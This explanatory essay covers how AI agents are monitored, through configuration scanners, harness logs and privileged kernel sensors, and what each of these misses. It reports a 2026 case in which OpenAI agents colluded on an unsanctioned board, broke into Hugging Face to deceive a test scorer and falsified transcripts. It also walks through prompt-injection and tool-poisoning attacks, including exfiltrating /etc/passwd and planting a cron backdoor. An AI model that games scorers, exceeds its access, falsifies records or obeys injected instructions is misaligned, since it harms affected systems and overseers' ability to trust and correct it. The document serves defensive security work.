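# Monitoring deployed AI agents: configuration scans, privileged runtime sensors, and the risks the monitors add

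## How AI agents run on a computer and where they can be observed

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it read files, run commands and call online services on a person's behalf. Companies use agents to write software, maintain servers and handle office work. Because agents can change the systems they work on, security teams want to know what each one is allowed to do and what it has done. Some teams run a configuration scan, which checks an agent's setup files, permissions and tool connections but does not monitor the agent as it runs. Others install a runtime sensor, which is software on the same machine that records, and sometimes blocks, what programs do as they run. Many also rely on logs that the agent's own software keeps.

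The word "agent" causes confusion because security engineers were using it for a monitoring program on a computer long before language models existed. The US standards institute's glossary entry, NIST's *Agent*, defines it both as a program on a host that analyses activity and takes preventive action, and as software that takes "self-directed actions" towards a goal that someone else has set. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, still uses "agent-based" for security products that place a monitoring program on each machine, which a newcomer could easily take to mean security work done by AI. From here on, "agent" always means an AI agent, and the monitoring program is called a sensor.

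### One request, step by step

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". When a developer types "fix the failing tests" into a coding agent, for example, the text goes first to the harness, which is the software and configuration around the model. The harness includes the model's instructions, permissions and tools, and the loop that executes its actions. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model.

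The harness assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It contains general instructions, a list of tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, last, the developer's message. Codex sends the prompt over the network to the model. The model replies with either a message for the developer, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. The request is only text. In one of Bolin's examples, it contains the name of the shell tool, a command that prints a README file, and the folder in which to run it.

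The harness controls whether the model's requested action is carried out. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer for approval before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, which recent versions use by default in the terminal, a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. If the command is allowed, the harness starts a shell, which starts the test program, which may start other programs. Each of these is a process, a running program with its own memory, and each new process is the child of the one that launched it. The child processes open source files, write temporary ones and may contact a download server. The harness adds their printed output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

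The harness therefore records the command and its output, but not necessarily what the child processes did in between. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent asked to tidy up some code. While searching for documentation, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and then plants a backdoor. A monitor in the harness might log that a script ran successfully, and a monitor in the operating system would log that a shell wrote to a file. Both entries are accurate, but neither looks alarming on its own.

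Extensions such as MCP servers complicate the path. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The harness starts a local server as a process, while a remote server runs on somebody else's machine. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network. Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, so those servers have to enforce their own limits. A server can also change its list of tools during a session.

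A skill is a reusable folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. Marketplaces offered more than a million skills by the time Pirch and colleagues wrote. A skill mostly describes how to reach a goal rather than listing fixed steps. The model chooses the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. Someone who inspects the folder beforehand therefore can't tell exactly what the agent will do, even after reading the instructions and any scripts.

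### What the kernel controls

The test program in the example cannot open a file by itself. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* describes the two modes in which a processor runs code on Windows, and Linux makes the same division. Applications, including the harness, the shell and the tests, run in user mode. Each has a private region of memory and cannot alter the data of another application or of the operating system. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode. On Linux it is the only part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware, according to *eBPF*, a glossary entry from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation.

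An application must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. On Linux, `execve` starts a program, `openat2` opens a file and `connect` opens a connection. Whatever language an agent's script is written in and whatever harness runs it, its effects on files, processes and the network pass through the kernel. Zheng and colleagues make this their main argument for observing at the kernel, because harnesses change quickly while system calls change slowly, and every child process uses them. The argument applies only within a single machine. When an agent deletes a database record through a remote MCP server, the local kernel handles a network connection, and the deletion happens under a different kernel.

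The kernel checks a program's privilege, meaning what the program may do, before carrying out most sensitive requests. A coding agent usually has the rights of the person who started it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's reach in the terminal as "Any command you could run". Root, the administrator account on Linux, has more power than ordinary users, and its processes traditionally "bypass all kernel permission checks", according to the manual page *capabilities(7)*. Linux now divides root's power into units called capabilities, so an administrator can, for example, let a program inspect other processes without letting it reboot the machine. Some capabilities are still very broad, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that the manual calls it "the new root".

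A root process still runs in user mode rather than kernel mode, and if it crashes, the rest of the machine normally keeps running. Code in kernel mode shares one memory space with the operating system, so a faulty driver can corrupt the system's data, and a driver crash takes down the whole computer. However, root can load new code into the kernel, so a process with root access can get code running in kernel mode.

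Most new Linux sensors collect their records with eBPF, which lets the kernel run small programs when a chosen event occurs, such as a system call or the arrival of network data. Before eBPF, adding functions to the kernel required either changing its source code or loading a kernel module, which runs in kernel mode without a safety boundary. Loading an eBPF program normally requires root rights or a narrower capability, CAP_BPF. Before the kernel accepts the program, a verifier checks that it will finish and will not read or write outside the memory open to it. According to the *eBPF Documentation*, the verifier is a safety tool and does not inspect what a program is doing. It can therefore pass a program that logs every file name on the machine.

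### Where an observer can stand

The developer's request has now passed through, or depended on, several points where someone could watch it. If the agent runs on rented machines, the cloud provider's management interface is another.

| Place | What an observer can read there | Access the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Instructions, permission settings, MCP server entries, skills | Permission to read the files |
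| Harness | Prompts, replies, tool calls and their output | The harness's log, or a hook (a command that the harness runs at fixed points) |
| Gateway on the network | Requests to the model and to remote services | Control of the route, and a way to read encrypted traffic |
| Kernel | New processes, file access and connections of any program on the host | Root, strong capabilities or a kernel driver |
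| Cloud provider's interface | Lists of machines, permissions, disk images, activity logs | A role in the customer's cloud account, usually read-only |

Monitoring at the harness gives the fullest account of a task and requires the least privilege. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain-text file in the user's home folder. This file contains most of a trace, the ordered record of an agent's prompts, replies, tool calls and system actions. But it belongs to the same user account that the agent uses to run commands. Pirch and colleagues compare the harness to a kernel because it stands between an untrusted actor, the model, and the machine's resources. Unlike a real kernel, the harness has no hardware boundary to protect it. In all four agents they tested, the file-access checks ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. A sensor in the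 kernel is better protected, at least until the agent gains root privileges.

A gateway is a server through which an organisation routes its agents' traffic. Codex lets its user choose where it sends model requests, so a company can route them through its own gateway and keep a copy of the traffic. But in Bolin's example, the model's reasoning reaches Codex as a short summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so neither the harness nor the gateway has the full reasoning in readable form.

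Customers can also have fewer options than the table shows. Claude Code's cloud sessions run by default on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. The customer does not administer the host there and may be unable to install a kernel sensor.

### Static and runtime, agentless and sensor-based

Product descriptions often merge two separate distinctions. The first, static or runtime, is about what is examined. A static check covers the agent's setup: which commands it may run without asking, which MCP servers it connects to, and what its skills contain. Runtime monitoring covers what the agent did or is doing. The second distinction, agentless or sensor-based, is about whether the observer has software on the host. The industry calls monitoring "agentless" when it uses files, cloud interfaces and existing logs with no sensor on the machine, even if the machine runs AI agents.

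Most configuration scans are agentless and most sensors watch behaviour, but whether a monitor uses a sensor on the host doesn't determine whether it observes configuration or runtime. A service that collects Claude Code's session files, or a cloud account's activity log, puts no sensor on the host but reads only runtime data. *Will the Cloud Kill Security Agents?* (Belak, 2022) lists detection from logs and network data under agentless runtime security, although its publisher, Sysdig, sells sensors and had little reason to favour the alternative. A sensor can also report a configuration change immediately.

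Neither distinction determines how soon a warning comes. Belak writes that "continuous monitoring" in agentless products usually means a scan every hour or every day, so a short-lived machine can start, do its work and disappear between scans. Warnings from logs can be just as late if nobody reads the logs until the next morning.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to isolate them from one another. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board,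 posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's own report, the attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had accessed its data. One of OpenAI's internal tools first raised an alert on July 19, about unusual calls to an interface that handled identities, and on July 20 the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

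This was a laboratory test, and OpenAI has said that the models ran without the safeguards it uses in its public products, so the episode does not show how often agents in ordinary companies misbehave. It is more informative about monitoring. OpenAI had records, and later gave the investigators some 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It also conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. More recording alone might not have ended the episode sooner if no one was acting on the existing records. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

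OpenAI has since increased its scrutiny of its agents' reasoning, tool use and actions. A company that wants to watch its own deployed agents this way has to give a monitor access to prompts, credentials, files or the kernel, which adds another program that can leak data, fail or be taken over by an intruder. The company therefore has to decide how much access is justified by what the monitor reveals.

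## The case for scanning configuration without installing a sensor

A company can learn a lot about its agents before it gives any monitor root access. The settings, tool lists and skills already exist as files or as records in a cloud account, and a scanner mostly needs permission to read them. Supporters argue that scanning covers a large organisation quickly, puts no load on the machines, adds nothing to the kernel and finds a dangerous setting before an agent uses it.

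Much of the argument predates AI agents and comes from companies that sell cloud security. One of them, Wiz, makes the case in *Agentless vs. Agent-Based Security*. Its software connects to a customer's cloud account and reads the list of machines, permissions and network settings from the provider's interfaces. It also makes temporary, read-only copies of the machines' disks, searches the copies for vulnerable software and unsafe settings, and then deletes them. The machines run nothing extra. Wiz mainly objects that a security team has to install, update and repair a sensor on every machine, and that any machine that starts without one goes unwatched. It adds that a sensor is a privileged program with a network connection, so an intruder who takes it over gains its access.

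Wiz concedes that a scanner outside the machine can't stop a process or quarantine a file, and that the method depends on cloud interfaces, which a company's own data centre may lack. For customers who want to follow live activity, it sells an eBPF sensor. Wiz presents this sensor as free of the risks of older ones, but it still runs code in the kernel. "Agentless first" therefore means scanning everything, then installing sensors where the scan isn't enough. Wiz also writes that its software covers short-lived machines as soon as they appear. That may be true of the list of machines, but a copied disk is only as recent as the last scan, so the gap between scans that Belak describes remains.

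Akamai, which sells a product called Agent Security, makes the same case for AI agents specifically. It says the product connects in minutes, is read-only by default, and needs no new software on the host or changes to the customer's code. Customers who want to block harmful requests can route chosen agents through a gateway.

The claim about timing has a basis outside the sales material. Suppose a settings file lets an agent run any Python program without asking. A scanner can report that permission the day somebody saves the file. A runtime sensor has nothing to record until the agent runs a program, and even then the record shows an ordinary Python process. Some faults never appear in behaviour. An agent whose owner left the company two years ago makes the same system calls as any other, and only a record of ownership reveals the problem.

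### A scan, step by step

Snyk, a security company, publishes a scanner called Agent Scan that covers most of the procedure. A developer runs one command on a laptop, and the scanner checks the usual install locations of 13 agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, for MCP configuration files and skills. It may miss an agent written in-house or installed in an unusual folder unless the developer supplies the path.

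Security teams can also run Agent Scan at regular intervals on every company laptop and collect the results in one place. Snyk names device-management software and CrowdStrike, which makes runtime sensors, as ways to do this. Some companies will therefore avoid installing a new sensor for their agents by relying on privileged software already on the laptop.

The scanner then has to work out what the files permit. An entry for a local MCP server typically contains a command, its arguments and environment variables, which are named values passed to a program when it starts and often include passwords or access keys. Agent Audit, an open-source scanner that Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) present in *AGENT AUDIT*, reads nine MCP configuration formats as structured data. It can therefore identify which strings are folders the server may open, and warn if one is too broad, such as the whole disk.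 Other rules check for secrets in environment variables, servers from unverified sources, missing authentication and too many servers.

A configuration file usually names a server without listing its tools. To get the list, Snyk's Agent Scan connects to each server and requests the tool descriptions, short texts that the harness passes to the model to explain what each tool is for. If the server is local, Agent Scan has to start it by running a command from the file it is inspecting. It asks the user to approve each command first. Agent Audit leaves this step to a separate command, `inspect`, which lists a running server's tools without calling them.

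Tool descriptions matter because they become part of the model's prompt. An attacker can hide an instruction in one, such as to read a private key and include it in the next request. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. But an honest-looking description proves little about the server behind it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that MCP servers declare their tools' inputs and outputs but not the access they need, so a server that offers to search files may also run shell commands.

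Some checks on tool names and descriptions are simple. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists the rules of MCP-Scan, which became Agent Scan after Snyk bought Invariant Labs. MCP-Scan reports a serious issue if a description mentions another server's tool, and a warning if it contains words such as "crucial" or "important", although many legitimate descriptions contain them too. Agent Audit counts how many single-letter edits would turn one server's tool name into another's, since an impostor may choose a name very close to a trusted one.

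Agent Scan sends skills, tool names and descriptions to Snyk's own service to catch instructions that no word list would. According to Bhardwaj, Snyk combines hand-written rules with a language model as a judge. The model can recognise a malicious instruction in unfamiliar wording, but an attacker can write text that misleads it. False alarms are also common. The scanners tested in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) found at least 85% of malicious skills but flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

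Bhardwaj proposes proof as an alternative to pattern matching. The paper's tool, SkillFortify, sorts a skill's access to each resource into four levels (none, read, write and admin) and tries to certify that the skill can't exceed the access it declares. The guarantee holds only within the paper's model of what skills can do. Bhardwaj also reports that, in the tests, one component, which analyzes how information moves through a skill, caught nothing that pattern matching had missed.

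A scanner can also warn about tools that are harmless individually but risky together, a combination Invariant Labs calls a toxic flow. An agent might have separate tools for fetching web pages, reading files on the laptop and sending messages. If an attacker puts instructions on a web page and the agent fetches that page during an unrelated task, the instructions could lead the agent to read private data and send it out. The scanner can identify this risk from the list of tools, before any attacker has written such a page. Many useful agents need all three abilities, though, so an owner may decide to accept the risk.

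The last step guards against later changes. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes how the scanner stores a hash of each tool description. A hash is a short string computed from the text, and changing even one character of the text produces a different hash. On the next scan, the program computes the hashes again and warns about any that don't match. This is meant to catch a "rug pull", in which an attacker offers a harmless tool until users have approved it and then swaps the description. Other tools hash more than descriptions. For example, MCPShield, which Bhardwaj reviews, keeps hashes of MCP server configurations in a lock file.

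An honest update changes the hash and produces the same warning as an attack, so somebody has to read the new text to tell them apart. The scanner compares hashes only when it runs, so it can miss a change in the middle of a session. The hash of a description also doesn't cover the server's code, which can change while the description stays the same.

### Agent Audit's rules and test results

Agent Audit examines the Python code of an agent's tools as well as configuration files. Its four scanners cover code, credentials, MCP configuration and privileges, and their findings feed 57 rules. These include rules that detect the very broad Linux capability CAP_SYS_ADMIN, settings that let a program act as root without a password, and MCP configurations that have changed from a stored baseline.

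Agent Audit traces whether text from a user or a model can reach a dangerous operation in the code, such as Python's `eval()`, which runs text as a program. It gives each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1. Findings inside a tool function start at 0.90, because a model's output is likely to arrive there, and findings in ordinary code start at 0.55. If the code appears to check or clean its input, Agent Audit multiplies the score by 0.20. It suppresses findings that score below 0.30. A finding needs 0.60 to count as a warning and 0.92 to reach the most urgent tier.

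A finding that starts at 0.90 therefore falls to 0.18 and disappears once the scanner detects a cleaning step. This cuts false alarms, but the list of cleaning steps includes `isinstance()`, a Python function that checks only a value's type. Malicious text would pass a check that the input is text, so the scanner could drop a real fault.

To test Agent Audit, Zhang and colleagues assembled 22 samples containing 42 vulnerabilities, drawn from published security flaws, patterns in real agent code and attacks on MCP configurations. Agent Audit found 40 of them and raised six false alarms. Two general code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 with no false alarms, although the published results for Bandit account for only 37 of the 42. The gap is mostly due to what the general scanners were built to find. Ten of the vulnerabilities involved MCP configuration, which Semgrep's rules did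 not cover. Because Zhang and colleagues wrote both the scanner and the test, Agent Audit could do worse on somebody else's samples.

All six false alarms came from the rules for MCP configuration. There were ten real MCP faults, so more than a third of the MCP warnings were wrong. One of the two vulnerabilities the program missed was a credential in a Markdown file, the plain-text format people usually use to write skills.

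The scan takes 0.87 seconds for 22,009 lines of Python, so a team can run it every time a developer submits a change. Rejecting any change with a serious finding keeps the fault from reaching a deployed agent. But the program follows data only within a single function, searches JavaScript and TypeScript only for text patterns, and doesn't test how an agent responds to malicious prompts.

### Listing agents through the cloud provider

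A file scanner can check only the agents whose files it can find. Cloud providers already keep a record of each agent on their platforms in order to run it, and an inventory tool can read these records with ordinary requests.

AWS's *get-harness* documents one such request, for agents on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service. A single call returns the agent's model, standing instructions, tools, remote MCP server addresses, skills and environment variables. It also returns the agent's role (the cloud identity whose permissions it uses) and the list of tools the agent may call. AWS allows all tools by default, so a scanner can quickly pick out agents whose owners never narrowed the list. The reply doesn't list the role's permissions, so the scanner has to look them up separately. For a skill stored in a code repository, the reply gives the address but not the skill's instructions.

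Scanning configuration takes fairly little access. ServiceNow's *Configure an IAM for Agent discovery* lists eight permissions as the minimum that the company's inventory product needs to read agent data on AWS Bedrock. All eight, which include ListAgents and GetAgent, are for listing or reading.

Microsoft Defender, a security product, collects similar records in a table that security staff can search. Its documented columns include each agent's instructions, declared tools, MCP servers, skills and owners, and the permissions it has requested and received. The table keeps repeated snapshots of every agent, so an analyst can work out roughly when one gained a new tool. Microsoft (2026) also published a list of common mistakes in agents built with Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents with little or no code, with ready-made searches for them. One search finds credentials written directly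 into an agent's actions, and others find agents that have MCP tools, lack instructions or have no active owner.

Such an inventory is only as complete as its sources. Microsoft's example search returns the agents registered with Agent 365, the company's management service. To find agents on laptops, Microsoft relies on devices enrolled in Defender for Endpoint, which uses a sensor, so this part of the inventory is not sensor-free. Akamai says it can find agents that no platform has catalogued, including those in virtual machines and containers, and Wiz makes a similar claim about self-hosted systems. These claims are plausible for agents that keep their configuration on disk, since a copy of the disk would include those files.

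Support also varies between clouds. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Agent Discovery*, the company's product reads both agent configurations and activity logs on AWS, but only configurations on Azure. Azure customers therefore learn what each agent may do but get no record of what it has done.

### Red Hat's survey of public repositories

In September 2026, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues at the software company Red Hat measured how often public GitHub repositories contain the faults that configuration scanners look for (*Scanning the Harness*, 2026). They started with 9,295 candidate repositories and removed 3,065 with no agent components, 1,633 with only instruction files, 1,322 with too few components, and about a hundred duplicates and failed scans. That left 3,171 repositories. Of these, 2,660 were assembled setups with at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP configuration,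 and 511 were collections of skills for other people to reuse.

The team's scanner, harness-eval, applied fixed rules to the files. It found at least one of three security exposures in 409 setups, or 15.4%.

| Exposure | Setups affected | Share of all 2,660 setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% of 1,063 with MCP configuration |
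| Broad approval to run commands, in settings | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% of 533 with hooks or settings |
| Broad approval to use tools, in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of 1,988 with skills |
| Any of the three | 409 | 15.4% | |

The right-hand column better shows how often people make each choice, because a project without MCP servers can't have an unpinned one. About one in four setups with MCP configuration had an unpinned package version.

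A typical unpinned entry runs `npx -y @scope/server`. The npx program fetches a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, and runs it. The `-y` flag skips the confirmation prompt before installing. Because the command has no version number, npx normally fetches the newest release unless a copy is already on the machine. Adding a version number, as in `npx -y @scope/server@1.0.15`, makes npx use the same release every time.

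The postmark-mcp package let agents send email through a service called Postmark. Its developer had taken the code from Postmark's official project and published it on npm under the same name. Koi Security, which exposed the problem, reported that the first 15 versions worked properly, but that a single line added in version 1.0.16 made the package copy every email to the developer's own server (Infosecurity Magazine, *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*).

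A setup with an unpinned entry would have picked up version 1.0.16 at its next fresh download, with no change to the configuration file. A scan the day before could have flagged the missing version number, though not the malicious code, which did not yet exist. Pinning would have kept the user on an earlier version until somebody chose to update. Pinning a server's package does not pin the other packages it depends on, so Kapner and colleagues recommend a lock file for those. A pinned package also receives no security fixes until somebody changes the version number.

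Broad execution grants weaken the harness's approval step. In a Claude Code settings file, the entry `Bash(python:*)` approves Python commands without restricting which program they run. Python can delete files, read keys and open network connections, so the entry comes close to approving anything the user's account can do, unless a sandbox or a stricter rule limits it. A developer who wants the agent to run one test script can approve only that script. Skills can include similar approvals, which in Claude Code last from when the skill is invoked until the user's next message.

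Kapner and colleagues count what the files contain and do not assume that a broad grant is a mistake. A developer might reasonably use one on a disposable test machine that holds no credentials.

### Errors and limits in the Red Hat figures

The study also exposed an error in the scanner's rules. The scanner treated a blanket approval of the Unix file-search command `find` as permission to run anything, because the command's `-exec` option can run another program on the files it finds. But in Claude Code, a blanket approval does not extend to `find` commands with `-exec` or `-delete`, which Anthropic's documentation covers separately. A second program that the team wrote to recheck the findings contained the same error.

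Kapner and colleagues removed 62 findings as a result, 36 in settings files and 26 in skills. The correction cleared 16 of the 83 setups that the scanner had flagged for broad approvals in settings. The two programs had agreed on these cases because the same team had made the same mistake about Claude Code in both.

What a setting does can also change between software versions. An entry in a project's own settings file could once turn on Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode. Since version 2.1.257, that entry has had no effect, so a scanner with older rules would raise a false alarm. The mode `dontAsk` sounds just as permissive, but it denies any action that would need approval.

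Other cases required judgement, such as when a suspicious file might have been a template or a test. The team gave these to a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, and one author reviewed the classifications by hand. The author agreed with the recorded label on 93.3% of 743 pairs of a repository and a rule, but on only 70.7% of the 157 pairs that the model had labelled. Chance alone would have produced about 62% agreement on those 157, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.23, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

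Those disputes barely affect the overall count, because most of them concerned other rules. Kapner and colleagues also counted three kinds of formal fault, such as a skill without a description, which brought the total to 475 setups, or 17.9%. Rejecting every disputed case would lower it to 474, and accepting every one would raise it to 488.

Rules that compared several files were much less reliable. One experimental rule looked for a route from a component that reads credentials to one that uses the network, much like a toxic flow. It flagged six repositories, all wrongly. Five used a key normally with the service that had issued it, and the sixth counted tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Another rule looked for references to missing files and flagged a third of all setups. In an automated review of 112 of its alerts, 42 concerned files the agent was supposed to create later.

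The study did not measure recall, the share of real faults that the scanner finds, because nobody reviewed the files in which it found nothing. The scanner's rules omit some build tools and Git commands that can also run code. Bhardwaj quotes Cisco's similar warning about its own skill scanner: "no findings does not mean no risk".

The sample favours projects that advertise their agent tooling, and private company configurations may look different. Kapner and colleagues did not observe any of the agents running. An approval in a file has no effect if nobody loads that component, and a sandbox or a company policy may limit what a loaded component can do. The figures therefore don't show how many of the 409 setups an attacker could have exploited.

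## The case for a privileged sensor on the host

Red Hat's team checked what agents were allowed to do but did not watch any of them run. An agent writes its plan as it goes, so a scan can show the limits on its actions but can't list the actions in advance. Any effects the plan has on the machine pass through the kernel, where a runtime sensor can record them as they happen.

Zheng and colleagues, who built the AgentSight sensor, give the example of telling an agent to "find and fix the bug in the authentication module". The agent might read a few files, compile the code and run the tests, or it might download a debugging tool first. A scan can't show in advance which it will do, although it can rule some steps out. If a working sandbox blocks all network access, the agent can't upload anything.

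*AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes a session in which a coding agent went through its loop five times in ten seconds, starting a new shell each time. The developer saw one reply, but in those ten seconds the kernel handled 64 requests to start a program. Both researchers work for Sysdig, and they describe only one session, so the number may not be typical.

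Agents are harder to monitor than ordinary software. A security team can usually learn how a program behaves and look for departures, because the program's code limits what it does. An agent can run anything its user could run, so its normal behaviour is very broad. This is a reason to watch agents closely, but it also means the sensor has no narrow standard to compare them with. Sysdig's rules therefore detect four events: somebody installs an agent, an agent reads a sensitive file, an unrelated program reads the folder where an agent keeps its access tokens, or somebody starts an agent with its safety checks switched off. Even for these rules, the sensor must identify which processes are agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex each look different in the list of running processes, so Sysdig had to write separate rules to identify them.

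Many of the instructions people give their agents concern events of this kind. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the instruction files of 64 popular repositories and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an agent's actions. About 29% concerned a single event, such as "Never push to main directly." Another 16% depended on several events, such as running the full test suite before committing a change. A scanner can find such instructions in a file, but only a record of what ran, and in what order, shows whether the agent obeyed them. The remaining statements concerned the content of files or the agent's reasoning and style, which process and file events don't reveal.

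### How AgentSight joins prompts to system actions

A list of system calls doesn't explain why an agent made them. The open-source tool AgentSight records both the system calls and the agent's conversation with the model, and tries to match the two.

The conversation travels over the network under TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, so anyone who copies the network data gets unreadable text. The harness passes readable text to the `SSL_write` function in a library such as OpenSSL for encryption, and gets the decrypted reply from `SSL_read`. AgentSight uses uprobes, which are probes on functions in ordinary programs, to attach a small eBPF program to each function and copy the text as it passes. The sensor needs no encryption keys or changes to the harness, but it needs root rights and collects the whole conversation in plain text. Models send their replies in many small pieces,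 which a separate AgentSight program outside the kernel puts back together.

This works only if the sensor can find the two functions. According to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29* documentation, Claude Code and programs that run on Node.js contain their own copies of the encryption library. A probe on the operating system's shared copy captures nothing from them, so AgentSight has to locate the right program file and attach its probes there. It can't use eBPF to capture conversations in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so it reads Cursor's session files instead. AgentSight therefore depends less on the harness for system calls than for prompts. The probes also copy only what the harness can read, so they can't recover the encrypted reasoning that OpenAI's servers send to Codex.

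AgentSight captures the agent's actions with a second set of probes, inside the kernel. It records program starts at a tracepoint, which is a fixed place in the kernel's code for attaching monitoring programs. It uses kprobes, which attach to the kernel's own functions, to follow calls such as `openat2` and `connect`. A busy machine produces too many of these events to keep, and most come from unrelated programs, so AgentSight filters them in the kernel. It starts with the agent's process, adds each descendant as it starts, and passes on only their events. A fixed filter that followed only `git`, for example, would miss the agent doing the same job with `curl` and a shell.

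AgentSight then uses three clues to match an action to a model's reply:

- **Process lineage:** the action came from the agent or one of its descendants.
- **Time:** the action followed the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Shared arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model's reply contains a command for the harness to run, `python tests/login.py`. If a shell descended from the agent starts Python with that file name 200 milliseconds later, all three clues (process ancestry, file name and timing) match. They don't always match, because an agent that runs two commands at once may produce two sets of actions in the same time window, and a script can open a file whose name never appeared in the reply.

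Finally, AgentSight gives the matched record to a second language model and tells it to act as a security analyst. The model returns a written assessment and a confidence score. It can recognise an attack that fits no existing rule, but it is slow and costs money. AgentSight therefore runs the analysis separately from the recording, and the agent may have finished the harmful action before the assessment arrives.

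Zheng and colleagues tested this on a staged attack. They asked a coding agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with hidden instructions (prompt injection). The instructions told the agent to read `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a Linux machine's user accounts, and send it to an outside server as if this were part of the build. AgentSight captured 521 events, from the first visit to the page to the upload, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

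Merging made the record about 14 times shorter and kept the steps that revealed the attack. But a build that sends a list of user accounts to a stranger is unusually easy to recognize as a problem, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the second model raised an alarm about harmless sessions. Their other two cases involved wasted work. In one, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. In the other, six coding agents working on one project delayed each other by locking files, which would be hard to notice in any one agent's log.

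### Following an action after the agent has exited

AgentSight's matching depends on the action happening soon after the reply and within the agent's family of processes. But an agent can leave something behind for another program to run later. For example, it can add a script to the schedule of cron, a Linux service that runs commands at set times, and then exit. Cron might start the script an hour later, long after the 500-millisecond window has closed, and the script wouldn't be a descendant of the agent.

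*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with labels that stay on the things an agent touches. Its sensor also uses probes on the encryption library to capture prompts. When the sensor recognises a new prompt, it gives the prompt a number and attaches that number to the part of the process that sent the prompt. Any child process inherits the number. If a numbered process writes to a file, AgentLoupe stores the number with the file's inode, the kernel's record of that file. Any process that later opens or runs the file takes on the number, even if the agent had nothing to do with starting that process. Network connections can pass on numbers in a similar way.

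Every AgentLoupe record therefore includes a prompt number, which an analyst can look up to find related records. AgentSight has to infer the same connection from timing and similar text.

To test the idea, Bao and colleagues had an agent write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The script opened a connection through which an attacker could control the machine. AgentLoupe made 165 log entries across five exchanges with the model. The entries covered the user's request, the creation of the script, the scheduler opening and running it, and the network connection. All belonged to the same labelled chain, so an analyst who noticed only the connection could trace it back to the exchange that had produced the script. The harness's log would have ended with the creation of the script and the schedule entry.

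In a second test, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read when they start. In a later session, a new agent read the file and then ran the attacker's command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that AgentSight would have missed the connection in both tests, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks for later work.

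Labels can also spread too far. If every program that reads a labelled file passes the label on to everything it writes, much of the machine's activity may soon be wrongly attributed to the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each new prompt a new number. When the second agent received its request, for example, it recorded a link to the earlier session rather than treating both as one chain. Users can also set labels to expire. Bao and colleagues say they have not measured how often the labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections. Two staged attacks show that the method can work, but not how reliable it would be over a month of ordinary use.

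A simpler version of the approach doesn't use prompts. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor that marks the agent's processes, the files they write, and other processes that read those files. In one test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated script on the same machine read it later. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of its two versions, on two types of processor. Langfuse, which records what an agent's own software reports, had no record of the unrelated script, but it did record the prompts and model calls, which Agent-Warden doesn't collect.

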